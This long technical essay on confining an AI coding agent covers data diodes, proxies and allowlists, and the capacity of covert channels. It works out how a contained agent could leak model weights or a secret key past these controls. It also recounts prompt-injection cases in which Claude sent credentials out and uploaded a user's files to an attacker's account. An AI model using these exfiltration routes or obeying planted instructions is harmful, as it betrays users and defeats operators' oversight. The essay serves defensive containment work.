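If the operators reverse the diode, patches can leave, but no reply or command can come back. Stevens recommends this for two networks that handle equally sensitive data when one is more strictly controlled. The staff of that network decide what to send, and nobody on the other network, including its administrators, can use the link to break in.

A diode that only lets data out would stop outsiders from sending an AI agent new instructions. It would also stop the agent from breaking into a remote computer by trying something, reading the response and trying again. But the operators could not use the link to send packages or tasks either, so they would have to load everything before the agent started.

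An outward diode does nothing to prevent exfiltration. Stevens warns that people seldom install diodes from a more secret network to a less secret one, because hostile code could send the secrets out. BAE Systems lists diodes that run at 100 megabits, 1 gigabit and 10 gigabits per second. At full speed, a terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours to cross the slowest, a little over two hours the second and 13 minutes the fastest.

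An outward diode is still useful for logs. In January 2026, security agencies from seven countries, led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published guidance on industrial networks (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The guidance, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, recommends diodes for bringing logs and other hard-to-inspect data into an isolated monitoring network. A coding agent's operators could copy its network records through a diode in the same way. The agent might fill the logs with misleading entries, but it could not use that link to alter records that had already crossed or to find out which of its actions had raised an alarm.

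### Two diodes facing opposite ways

Installing one diode in each direction addresses these limits, but it also gives the agent's network a two-way connection with the outside. Each diode still passes data only one way, with packages coming in through the first and patches going out through the second.

The remaining protection depends on the computers at the outer ends. If an outer computer forwards every request from the agent to the internet and returns the answers through the inward diode, the agent has ordinary internet access. If the outer computer accepts only the names of packages on the mirror, the agent has much less freedom, but the restriction comes from a list and the software that applies it. Because that software has to read messages written by the agent, a flaw in it could let a malformed message take control of the outer computer. The software therefore becomes part of the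 trusted base, which the diodes were supposed to keep small.

Owl Cyber Defense recommends pairs of diodes for two-way traffic, provided that unalterable controls limit the types of data that can travel each way. It claims that this is as secure as any product based on unidirectional gateways, but that is only a comparison with its competitors' products. NCSC is more critical, and calls a diode in each direction an "anti-pattern", a common design to avoid, when software on the more trusted side processes the untrusted content and coordinates the two flows. Even for a single inward diode, it does not consider software that cleans the content afterwards a full solution, because that software may have flaws. It wants hardware to at least verify the content's structure first.

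Although the two positions differ, both depend on the controls over content. Hardware could check that a request or a patch has a fixed length and contains only permitted characters, which would make the software behind the hardware much harder to attack. But this check would let the key through, because the key is also well-formed text.

Separate paths still have some value. The New Zealand intelligence agency GCSB notes in its government security manual that they make it much harder for an attacker to break in and take information out by the same route. The coding agent's operators could get more from them by ensuring that nothing coming in depends automatically on what goes out. They could send in a fixed set of packages every Monday, whatever the agent has written, and send its patches only to a reviewer. The agent could then influence what it receives only by influencing a person, which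 is slower than sending a request to a server and gives that person a chance to notice. The drawback is that the agent would have to wait until Monday for a missing package.

### A one-way channel into an AI terminal

*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, March 2026) applies the case for one-way links to AI. It describes a terminal, for places such as clinics, banks and defence sites, that runs an AI model on its own hardware and has no network interface. The terminal receives encrypted data by satellite or terrestrial broadcast, or through a data diode, and reads the decryption key from an optical code on a phone held up to its camera. The prototype used a satellite receiver and a small model with about two billion parameters.

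Srinivasan and Vasu assume a remote attacker who may control any computer on any connected network, intercept or alter any traffic, and have the resources of a state. The attacker cannot touch the terminal, show anything to its camera, plug anything into it or transmit radio signals to its antenna. To compromise the terminal, the attacker needs a channel that they can write to, that the terminal reads from, and that they can reach without being there or operating a radio transmitter. Srinivasan and Vasu examine the broadcast receiver, the USB ports, the camera, the microphone and the display, and find that none meets all three conditions. They also model the institution's network as a graph of devices and connections. The terminal is not on the graph, so a worm that spreads along the connections cannot infect it.

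The graph argument is valid but nearly true by definition, because Srinivasan and Vasu include only devices with network interfaces in the graph. It also doesn't cover every design they allow. They let the inbound channel be an ordinary internet connection with sending disabled in software, and a terminal with such a connection has a network interface.

Srinivasan and Vasu's security argument depends mostly on its assumptions. They assume that nobody tampered with the hardware during manufacture, that the encryption is sound, that the site is physically secure, and that the terminal verifies a digital signature on all incoming data before doing anything else with it. They treat the broadcaster as trusted and do not claim that the software is free of flaws. The signature requirement suits a clinic that receives data from one known sender, but it suits the coding agent poorly because strangers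 wrote most of the packages on the company's mirror, and the mirror's signature would show only that a package came from the mirror. Anyone who publishes a package that the mirror copies can put text in front of the agent from anywhere in the world, which meets all three conditions for remote compromise.

More importantly for containment, every attacker in the threat model is outside the terminal and trying to get in. Srinivasan and Vasu do not consider an AI model inside the terminal that is trying to send something out, and their design gives it a way to do so. The terminal shows its results on its screen as optical codes, which the patient's own phone reads. The phone is on a network, and they place it outside the terminal's trust boundary. They classify interception of the codes as a physical attack, which is reasonable if the threat is an eavesdropper, but an AI model could get data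 out without any interception because the phone is supposed to read whatever the screen shows.

The missing return channel also makes the terminal harder to control. Operators can broadcast a command to restart it or revoke its access, but the command must wait for the next broadcast cycle, and the terminal cannot confirm that it arrived. Operators learn that a restart worked only when somebody next starts a session. Operators trying to shut down a misbehaving agent behind an inward diode would have the same problem, so a switch on the agent's power supply would be better.

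### Paths around the diode

A diode guarantees the direction of flow through one link, and NCSC says it "solely ensures data directionality". Establishing that there is no other link requires checking the whole building. Story and den Besten's test equipment shows how easily a second link appears. An ordinary network cable also joined the two computers so that the sender could control the receiver during experiments, and both computers were on the campus network. They configured the software to send test data through the diode and watched the activity lights to confirm that it did. This was adequate for measuring packet loss, but in a containment system either of the other connections would have made the diode pointless.

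Stevens recommends physically protecting the diode because anyone with access to the room can add the missing fibre or run a cable around the device. An inspector also has to check every other port on the machines behind the diode, including wireless interfaces, and repeat the inspection after the next maintenance visit.

People can also carry information back past a one-way gateway. Stevens insists that the list of missing serial numbers must not go back electronically, because that would create a possible covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it. Carrying the list by hand slows the channel down, but software on the receiving side still determines which numbers appear on it, so operators who do not trust that software should treat the list like any other output. A gateway that keeps losing packages also weakens security, because it gives staff a reason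 to bring them in on a USB drive, which can leave the agent's network with data on it.

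## Egress filters and allowlists

A coding agent behind an inward diode has to wait for someone to send it a missing package. To fetch packages itself, it needs a two-way connection, and an egress filter then limits which connections it can open. The filter usually uses an allowlist, which blocks every destination not listed (default deny). This is safer than a list of banned sites because a forgotten entry delays the agent's work instead of leaving the agent a way out.

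### What a filter can base its decision on

A message on the internet carries an IP address, the number of the machine that should receive it. It usually also carries a port, a second number that identifies which program on that machine should handle the message. A filter can always read both but can learn little from them, because large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same address, and port numbers are only conventions that any program can ignore.

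Operators usually write allowlists in domain names, such as packages.example.com. A directory service called DNS translates each name into a network address. A filter that decides by name relies on the agent's program to supply the name of its destination and on DNS to return the right address.

A web request also has a type and a path. GET requests retrieve data and POST requests submit it, while the path identifies a page or file on the site. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the type, path and content from anyone between the two ends. A filter that does not decrypt the traffic can identify the site and roughly how much data passed, but cannot determine whether the program downloaded a package or uploaded a file.

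| Basis for the decision | What it establishes | What it misses | Readable under TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Which machine receives the data | Which of the machine's sites receives it | Yes |
| Port | Which service the traffic is nominally for | What the traffic really is | Yes |
| Domain name | Which site the program asked for | What the site does with the data | Yes, as the program states it |
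| Request type and path | Whether the request nominally reads or writes, and where | Data that the agent puts into a request to read | Only after decryption |
| Content | The text or file itself | Data in a form the filter does not recognise | Only after decryption |

To check the last two, the filter has to end the encrypted connection, inspect the request, and open a second encrypted connection to the site. The agent's machine must accept the filter's certificate in place of the site's. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes this option for a firewall around automated AI workflows. By default, the firewall's rules name only domains and, optionally, a protocol. Rules about paths require decryption, which GitHub advises switching on only when necessary. Every password sent through a decrypting filter is also readable inside it, so a flaw in the filter does more damage.

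The alternative is to block whatever the filter cannot inspect. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a read-only mode for OpenAI's coding agent that permits only request types meant for reading. It also disables one type of general-purpose tunnel entirely, because the filter cannot detect whether an encrypted tunnel carries a read or a write.

Even if a filter can decrypt the traffic, it may not recognize what the content means. A filter that searches for the 64 characters of the secret key will find an exact copy, but the agent can write the same 256 bits in many other forms.

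### One request through a proxy

Suppose the coding agent's virtual machine has a single network connection, which leads to a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. The proxy runs on a separate machine, and its allowlist has one entry, the package mirror's name with port 443. When the agent installs a package, the following happens:

1. The installer asks the proxy for a connection to the mirror's name on port 443.
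2. The proxy compares the name and port with the allowlist and finds a match.
3. The proxy looks up the address for that name and checks that the address is acceptable.
4. The proxy opens the connection and records the time and the name.
5. The installer and the mirror set up encryption, and the installer requests the package. The proxy relays bytes that it cannot read.

A request for a public documentation site fails at the second step. The proxy checks the allowlist before it looks up the address, because the lookup itself can send the domain name to servers outside the company.

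The third step is needed because whoever owns a name chooses where it leads, so a permitted name could lead to an internal machine, such as the server with the weights. The proxy in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refuses a permitted name that leads only to local addresses, such as those of the user's own machine. It still allows connections to a permitted name that leads to another machine on the same private network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a broader check that also blocks private addresses. OpenAI acknowledges that this check reduces the risk without eliminating it, because the software does not tie the connection to the address it checked. It tells users who expect hostile DNS to enforce limits at a lower layer as well.

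The virtual machine's only network route is through the proxy, so a program that tries to connect directly fails. The design therefore achieves complete mediation for network traffic. Because the proxy runs outside the virtual machine, an agent with full control of the machine still cannot edit the allowlist.

### How current coding agents are confined

An exercise at Anthropic shows why developers of AI agents want egress filters. In February 2026, a researcher there tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a learned monitor had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would work in such a case, namely egress controls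 and rules that keep the credentials out of reach. A sandbox that denies network access by default also reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, so users were interrupted less often.

Coding agents differ in their default network restrictions. On a user's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and its list of allowed domains then starts empty. OpenAI's Codex, when run locally, starts with network access off, but if the user turns access on without also turning on a separate proxy, commands can connect anywhere. For tasks that run on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setup script that runs with full internet access, after which the agent works offline unless the user allows otherwise. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has a firewall and a recommended allowlist turned on by default.

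| Product | Network access by default | A limit that the maker states |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code on the user's computer | Unrestricted by the sandbox, which is off; no domains pre-approved once it is on | The proxy decides by the name the program supplies and does not examine encrypted content |
| Anthropic: Claude Code in the cloud | Package sites and other listed domains | Traffic to GitHub and to connected outside tools does not pass through the allowlist |
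| OpenAI: Codex on the user's computer | Off | The check on where names lead is incomplete |
| OpenAI: Codex in the cloud | On during setup, off while the agent works | If the user turns access on, planted instructions could leak code or secrets |
| GitHub: Copilot cloud agent | Recommended allowlist | The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, and sophisticated attacks may bypass it |

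The recommended lists are far longer than the single entry in the running example. OpenAI's preset for common dependencies has about 70 domains, and the default list for Claude Code in the cloud has more than 100. Both include code-hosting sites and the domains of large cloud companies, where the public can open accounts. OpenAI offers the presets because finding the right domains can take trial and error.

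Several of the stated limits concern what the filters cover. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox that covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate rules, so it may still reach domains missing from the sandbox's allowlist. Li and colleagues found the same gap. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole program inside a container or virtual machine.

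A fixed rule can also have exceptions that aren't governed by fixed rules. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, a person or a classifier model approves the retry, or it runs without any check. In one mode, Claude names the extra hosts a command needs and the classifier reviews them. Anthropic provides settings that disable the retry and lock the allowlist. If a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting, commands run outside the sandbox by default, but another setting makes the program stop instead. The filter works as a fixed rule only if an administrator sets all of these correctly. Failures of network barriers in 2026 included misconfigured test environments and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

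Many exceptions exist to keep useful tools working. Most database programs cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to a permitted host, because they do not use the proxy. Docker, a common tool for running packaged software, does not work there either. A user can exclude such commands from the sandbox, but the commands then run with the user's full access. OpenAI's policy for its own staff instead permits expected destinations, blocks some others outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026).

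### Permitted destinations that accept the wrong data

A filter can apply its rule correctly and still let data leak through an allowed destination. This happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's API for the product to work. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a credential for an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because the API was on the list.

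Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function it offers. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of acceptable destinations.

The standard remedy is to permit a narrower set of requests. Anthropic added a proxy that passes requests to its interface only if they carry the credential issued to that session, so checking whose account a request uses only requires comparing two strings. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. This placement works against planted instructions, but it would be weaker against an agent with full control of the virtual machine, which could tamper with the proxy.

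Other products restrict requests by type or path. Users of Codex in the cloud can allow only GET and two similar request types. For Claude Code in the cloud, a proxy accepts API requests only for GitHub repositories (stored projects) that the user has attached to the session. Both measures also block some legitimate work. An agent limited to GET cannot submit a patch over the web, and many services use POST even for searches. The GitHub proxy rejects all requests to one of GitHub's APIs, so common commands for handling issues and proposed changes fail.

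Even a filter that allows only read requests can let data out, because the agent writes the path in each request. Anthropic warns that any arrangement that permits outgoing traffic can leak whatever the agent can read. Operators can respond by giving the agent less to read. Claude Code has an experimental option that gives commands a placeholder instead of a credential, while the proxy substitutes the real one in requests to chosen hosts. If the 256-bit key is a password for some service, the coding agent could then use it without holding it. But this cannot protect the source code the agent is working on, and the agent can still ask the service to do anything the credential allows.

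### Permitted services that reach further than the agent

An egress filter controls which machines an agent can contact directly, but not where those machines send data next. If an allowed machine passes data to others on request, the agent can influence those machines too, as well as any machines further along the chain. An allowlist with one entry may therefore give the agent access to many machines.

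In the running example, the mirror might fetch a package from the internet whenever someone asks for one it lacks. That second request would carry the package's name out of the company, while the proxy's log would show only an internal connection. If the mirror accepted arbitrary web addresses instead of package names, the agent would have internet access through it. A flaw in the mirror's software could have the same effect. Anthropic closed a path of this kind when it repaired Cowork, by having the new proxy also block request fields that would make a server fetch something on the sender's behalf.

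Credentials also extend an agent's reach. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists over-broad access tokens among the conditions that let an attacker move from one system to another. If the token that lets the coding agent download packages also lets it publish them, the agent could change what every other user of the mirror installs. The survey also counts a compromised outside service as a type of attacker, and an allowlist offers no protection against it because the service is on the list.

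Operators can remove the connections that lead from permitted services to other services. A mirror with no outside connection, which a separate process fills on a schedule, can give the agent only what the mirror already holds. Codex in the cloud similarly downloads dependencies before the agent starts, and it also removes stored secrets at that point. Codex's web search by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains rather than live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to planted instructions, but it also means that a search need not trigger a visit to an unknown third party's server. These restrictions leave the agent with missing packages and outdated pages, much as a diode would. Operators also have to inspect each permitted service and every service it can reach in turn.

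### Flaws in the filter itself

A filter is a program that reads input from the agent it is supposed to contain. Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation software held across its products, while its own custom proxy failed in Cowork. The proxy did what its rule required, so the fault was in the rule. But Anthropic has also had to repair flaws in the surrounding code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of Claude Code acting on material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In each case, Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading the project's settings.

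Other agent software has a worse record. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 vulnerabilities, five of them critical, catalogued over about six months in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. They tested it and three similar agents and found that several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. All four agents enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processed untrusted input, so a flaw in that code could undermine the restrictions. One of the four was deliberately small, which Pirch and colleagues note makes a program easier to audit but does not by itself isolate anything.

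When an allowed destination gives the agent too much access, the filter can apply finer rules, but each finer distinction requires more software that could be wrong. A filter that compares addresses needs little code. To compare names, it must also handle DNS. To restrict request types and paths, it must decrypt traffic and interpret web protocols, including malformed messages written by the agent.

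Operators can add layers, for example a simple address filter on the company's network behind the proxy. Dehghantanha argues that several safeguards are necessary because no single one is reliable against the worst inputs. The value of extra layers depends on whether they fail independently. If two filters each fail on one attempt in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, both fail on one attempt in 10,000. But if half of each filter's failures come from a shared cause, such as a wrong entry copied into both lists, both fail on about one attempt in 200. Layers from different makers, with separately written rules, fail more independently, but each one needs maintenance and can block legitimate work for reasons that are hard to trace.

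The other approach is to keep one filter small enough to analyse completely, or to prove its code correct. Moon and Varshney's verified allowlist shows that this is feasible for simple comparisons. A verified comparison of names would still depend on DNS and on the permitted service. It would also have to accept or refuse a whole destination, because it would not interpret requests.

### Rules about places and policies about purposes

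An operator's policy usually specifies a purpose, such as "the agent may download the packages this project needs". A filter cannot check purpose, so the operator writes a rule about destinations, such as "the agent may connect to the package mirror". The rule matches the policy only while the mirror does nothing except supply packages.

The mirror's behaviour can change without any change to the rule. An administrator might enable fetching on demand, or the mirror's maker might add a file-sharing feature. The filter would still enforce the rule exactly, and its log would show the same permitted name as before. Anthropic notes a similar problem with remotely hosted tools, whose behaviour can change at any time after a user approves them.

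A filter can check some parts of a request's purpose if the rule states them as facts about the request. For example, Anthropic replaced "requests to our interface" with "requests to our interface that carry this session's credential". But no field in a request shows whether the agent wants a package for the project or is using the package's name to send a message, so the two requests can be identical.

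Allowlists that someone else maintains are even less fixed, because the permitted sites can change while the operator's setting stays the same. GitHub recommends that users of its workflow firewall write "python" instead of naming individual package sites, since this is easier to maintain, and OpenAI intends to keep updating its preset list. An operator who wants a stable rule has to list each site by name and review what each service can do, both at the start and whenever the service adds a function.

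## Covert channels and how their capacity is measured

If an allowlist restricts the coding agent to the package mirror, the agent can still choose which packages to request, in what order and when. Each choice can act as a covert channel to anyone who can observe it. If operators cannot close such a channel, they need to know how much information it can carry.

### Lampson's three kinds of channel

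In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. If the program gives wrong answers, the customer at least has evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are things, such as files, that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, which the program's owner has to see. A standard form for bills can reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not easily to zero. Covert channels, in his narrow sense, are things nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

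For the coding agent, a folder shared with other users would be a storage channel, the patch is a legitimate channel, and the timing of package requests is a covert one. Agents can also communicate with each other through storage, as OpenAI's agents did when they built a message board during a 2026 evaluation.

Lampson's simplest solution was to forbid the program to call any other program, including the operating system, but he considered this impractical. His alternative, masking, lets the customer determine everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Customers would therefore set their own bills, as companies do when they send a purchase order, which the supplier can refuse. For covert channels, the operating system would have to make the program's visible behaviour match the customer's specification, for instance by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary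 disk accesses. This could use a lot of computing resources, so Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead, for customers who can accept some leakage.

### Storage and timing channels

In 1985 the US Department of Defense adopted the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria as its standard for evaluating computer security. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, defines a covert channel more broadly than Lampson did, as any channel a program can use to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. The section describes two types. In a storage channel, one program writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the system, which changes the response times another program observes.

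*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), the official companion to the criteria, gives examples of both storage and timing channels. Many operating systems number running programs in the order they start. If a program starts two others and they receive the numbers 41 and 43, it can infer that somebody else started one in between. This is a storage channel because the information passes through a stored counter. A timing channel can arise when two programs take turns on one processor. When the first has a lot to do, the second waits longer, so the second can use a clock to tell whether the first is busy.

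### How to calculate capacity

The capacity of a channel is the greatest rate at which it can carry information reliably. A choice between two equally likely messages conveys one bit, a choice among four conveys two, and a choice among eight conveys three. One can therefore calculate the capacity of a noiseless channel by counting the different messages it could carry in a given time.

Suppose a channel has a short signal that lasts one unit of time and a long signal that lasts two, and the receiver never confuses them. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, analyse this case. In three units, the sender can send three different messages: short-short-short, short-long and long-short. Let N(t) be the number of messages that last exactly t units. Each message starts either with a short signal, which leaves t − 1 units for the rest, or with a long signal,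 which leaves t − 2. Therefore

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

| Time available | Different messages | Bits conveyed | Bits per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.32 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 89 | 6.48 | 0.65 |
| 100 | about 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 68.96 | 0.69 |

Over long times, each extra unit of time multiplies the number of messages by a nearly constant factor x. Substituting xᵗ for N(t) and simplifying gives x² = x + 1. The positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, the golden ratio. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of this number, about 0.69 bits per unit of time.

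*Noise Effects Upon A Simple Timing Channel* (Moskowitz, 1990) calculates that a sender who uses a simpler method, sending one signal in every two-unit slot, conveys only 0.5 bits per unit. If the sender can also use signals of three, four or more units, the capacity rises towards one bit per unit. An operator who measures only the most obvious way of using a channel may therefore underestimate its capacity by half.

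Noise reduces capacity. Moskowitz adds a random delay to each signal in the two-unit slots, so some short signals arrive late enough to look like long ones. If the average delay is one unit, this happens to 37% of short signals, and the capacity falls from 0.5 to about 0.22 bits per unit. Longer delays reduce it further but never to zero. Lampson had already noted that a sender can encode a message so that it gets through reliably, as long as the program has any effect on the system, however small.

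### The 1985 thresholds

The 1985 guideline classes a covert channel as "high" if it can carry more than 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it did not seem appropriate to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device displayed it. The guideline accepts channels below one bit per second in most settings, because some are so deeply built into a system that reducing their capacity would be very costly. Wherever possible, the system should also be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit every ten seconds.

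| Capacity in bits per second | Treatment in the guideline | Data that could leave in a day | Time to send the 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | High if above this | 1.08 megabytes | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 | Acceptable in most settings if below this | 10.8 kilobytes | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| 0.1 | Auditable where possible if above this | 1.08 kilobytes | 43 minutes |

At one bit per second, the coding agent could send about 1,800 words of plain text in a day. It would need roughly 250,000 years to send the terabyte of weights, but it could send the key within minutes.

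Gligor supports the intent of the guideline but objects that its limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second do not follow from any specific policy. He argues that the limit should depend on what the computer holds. For example, one system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. Each image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so less than 0.2% of the collection leaks in an hour. Gligor considers this threat negligible, although the channel is 100 times faster than the "high" threshold. By contrast, another system generates 64-bit encryption keys that remain in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a key in less than 11 minutes, so he recommends a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, at which the key would expire before all of it had leaked.

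By the same reasoning, if the company never changes the coding agent's key, a channel with any capacity above zero could eventually leak it. Replacing the key every day would make a channel of just under 0.003 bits per second acceptable.

### When the secret is short

A covert channel with zero capacity can still be unsafe, because capacity measures the rate a channel can sustain over unlimited time. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a noiseless channel that slows down as it is used. The first bit takes one unit of time, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate falls towards zero, so the capacity is zero, but the first four bits arrive within 15 units.

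Sending the 256-bit key over this channel would take longer than the age of the universe, even if each unit lasted a billionth of a second. Moskowitz and Kang's other example is more worrying for a key. That channel carries 100 bits perfectly in the first unit and only noise afterwards, but it also has zero capacity. A similar channel with a larger initial burst could carry the entire key in the first unit.

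They therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies how many bits may leak, in how much time, and how accurately the receiver may recover them. For example, the operators of the coding agent might require that nobody can obtain more than 20 bits of the key with 90% accuracy before the key is replaced each day. Such a rule is harder to check than a capacity because it also covers how the channel behaves at the start.

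*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information gets out from systems that fail only if information leaves continuously at a high enough rate. A company that protects only the weights has the second kind of system and can reasonably rely on capacity, but if it also protects a key, it has the first kind.

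### Shared resources, schedules, noise and audit

The most thorough defence is to remove whatever the sender and receiver share. If each program has a fixed portion of memory, one program cannot signal to another by using up the memory, but one portion may be idle while another is full. A connection between processor and memory cannot be divided into portions in this way, but the operating system can run programs of different secrecy levels at different times. Gligor notes that this leaves all but one processor idle if every waiting program has a different level. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

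Computers are much cheaper now, so a company could give the coding agent its own physical machine. That would remove the covert channels through a shared processor and cache, including the cache timing channel that seL4's proofs don't cover. The agent would still share the network and the mirror with other users.

A fixed schedule prevents the agent from sending information through timing while leaving the shared resource in place. Suppose the proxy forwards one request of a fixed length every minute, and sends a dummy request if the agent has not made one. Someone who can see only the encrypted traffic then learns nothing from its timing or size. The agent may have to wait a minute for each package, and its choice of package still conveys information to anyone who can read the mirror's records. If the mirror holds 1,024 packages, each choice can convey ten bits, so the agent can send the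 key in 26 minutes.

Some ways of adding noise slow the system only slightly. For example, an operating system can give new programs random numbers instead of consecutive ones, which reduces the capacity of the numbering channel to a negligible level. Gligor also reports a technique called "fuzzy time", which randomises how the time that programs observe relates to real time, and which slowed one type of computer by only 5% to 6%. Running extra programs to disturb a channel works less well, because it removes at most about 75% of the capacity of typical channels and slows the whole system. Even a 75% reduction in a channel of one bit per second would only lengthen the time needed to send the key from about four minutes to 17.

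Moskowitz and Kang show that adding noise to a covert channel can greatly slow ordinary updates. In their example, a database accepts an update only if every participant votes for it, and a participant with access to secrets can signal to one without access by voting for or against. The system can disguise these signals by making participants reject updates at random. With 15 participants who each reject one update in ten, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits per vote, and an ordinary update needs about five attempts. If they each reject three in ten, the capacity falls to about 0.005 bits, but an ordinary update needs about 210 attempts.

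Delays can be more selective. In some channels, one program uses up a resource so that another program's request fails and returns an error. Gligor recommends delaying only the error message. Such errors are rare in normal use, so the delay slows down anyone who uses the channel and hardly affects anyone else.

Auditing leaves the channel open but records its use, to deter or catch people who use it. Gligor describes several difficulties. The same system call may be innocent or part of a covert message, depending on the circumstances. One call may also serve several channels, so a sender can disguise a message by spreading it across them. Auditors usually cannot tell what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. For some timing channels, auditing is impractical. A sender who needs only 43 minutes to leak the key may also finish before anyone reads the log.

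### The Naval Research Laboratory's pump

Kang and Moskowitz designed the pump to let a less secret system send messages to a more secret one and receive acknowledgements, which a data diode does not allow. The pump combines a buffer with carefully chosen noise to limit how much the more secret system can convey through the timing of those acknowledgements.

In an ordinary connection, the secret side can acknowledge one message quickly and the next slowly, which gives it a timing channel like the one in the calculation above. The pump sits between the two sides and works as follows:

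1. The less secret system sends a message to the pump.
2. The pump stores the message in its buffer and acknowledges it after a random delay.
3. The pump separately passes the message to the secret system and waits for that system's acknowledgement.
4. When the acknowledgement arrives, the pump deletes its copy of the message. If none arrives, it sends the message again.

The pump sets the random delays so that their average matches the secret side's recent response times. If it acknowledged messages much faster than the secret side could process them, the buffer would fill. Each new message would then have to wait for the secret side to remove an old one, so the secret side could directly control the timing of acknowledgments. If the pump acknowledged messages much more slowly, both sides would waste time waiting. The design sets no fixed maximum delay, because the secret side could send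 a clear signal by exceeding one.

The secret side can still influence the average by responding slowly for a while, but the average covers many messages, so each change takes a long time and also slows later signals. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that a pump whose buffer holds n messages reduces the worst-case capacity to less than 1/n of its original value. For example, if acknowledgements take at least ten milliseconds, the unprotected channel can carry up to 100 bits per second, and a buffer of 100 messages would reduce this to less than one bit per second. This estimate is weaker evidence than a proof covering every strategy, because they considered only three strategies that the secret side might use and relied partly on judgement for the third.

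A pump could replace the inward diode in the coding agent's network. The outer computer could then detect which packages were missing and resend them without a person carrying a list. This benefit is worth a leak of one bit per second if only the weights need protection, but not if the agent can read the key. The laboratory built the pump, but *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005) also describes difficulties with manufacturing and certifying it.

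### A gateway for AI data centres

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies several of these defences to an entire AI data centre in order to verify future international agreements on AI. An inspector wants to know that the data centre's operator is not running undeclared work and smuggling out the results, while the operator does not want the inspector to read its data.

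All traffic would pass through a gateway, which treats outgoing data in three ways. First, it rewrites parts of each packet's header, the addressing and control information in front of the content. Some header fields can hold almost any number, so the operator could hide a message in them. The gateway sets unused fields to zero and replaces others with random numbers, because predictable values there would make connections easier to hijack. Each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither party can choose the random numbers alone.

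The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It also computes a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does, and sends only the hash to the inspector. The inspector can later require the operator to produce the data behind a hash and rerun the computation in a separate, secure facility. Optical splitters, which passively copy the light in a fibre, let each party check the other's equipment, so they do not need a processor that both trust.

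Cankaya and colleagues do not expect to prevent every leak of a few bits, and they estimate what would remain:

| Remaining channel | Basis of the estimate | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets sent in each period | Up to 625,000 small packets in ten milliseconds on a fast link | About 19 bits per period, or 1,900 bits per second |
| Choices in the AI model's output | 0.1 bits in each token from 200,000 processors at full load | About 40 million bits per second |
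| Faked hardware failures | 96 failures a day, each interrupting a response at a chosen point | About 1,000 bits per day |

The order of packets from different connections could carry far more information than the number of packets. The proposed remedy is to fix both the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections, which would leave only the opening and closing of connections as a signal. Faked failures are slow but could still carry the 256-bit key in about six hours.

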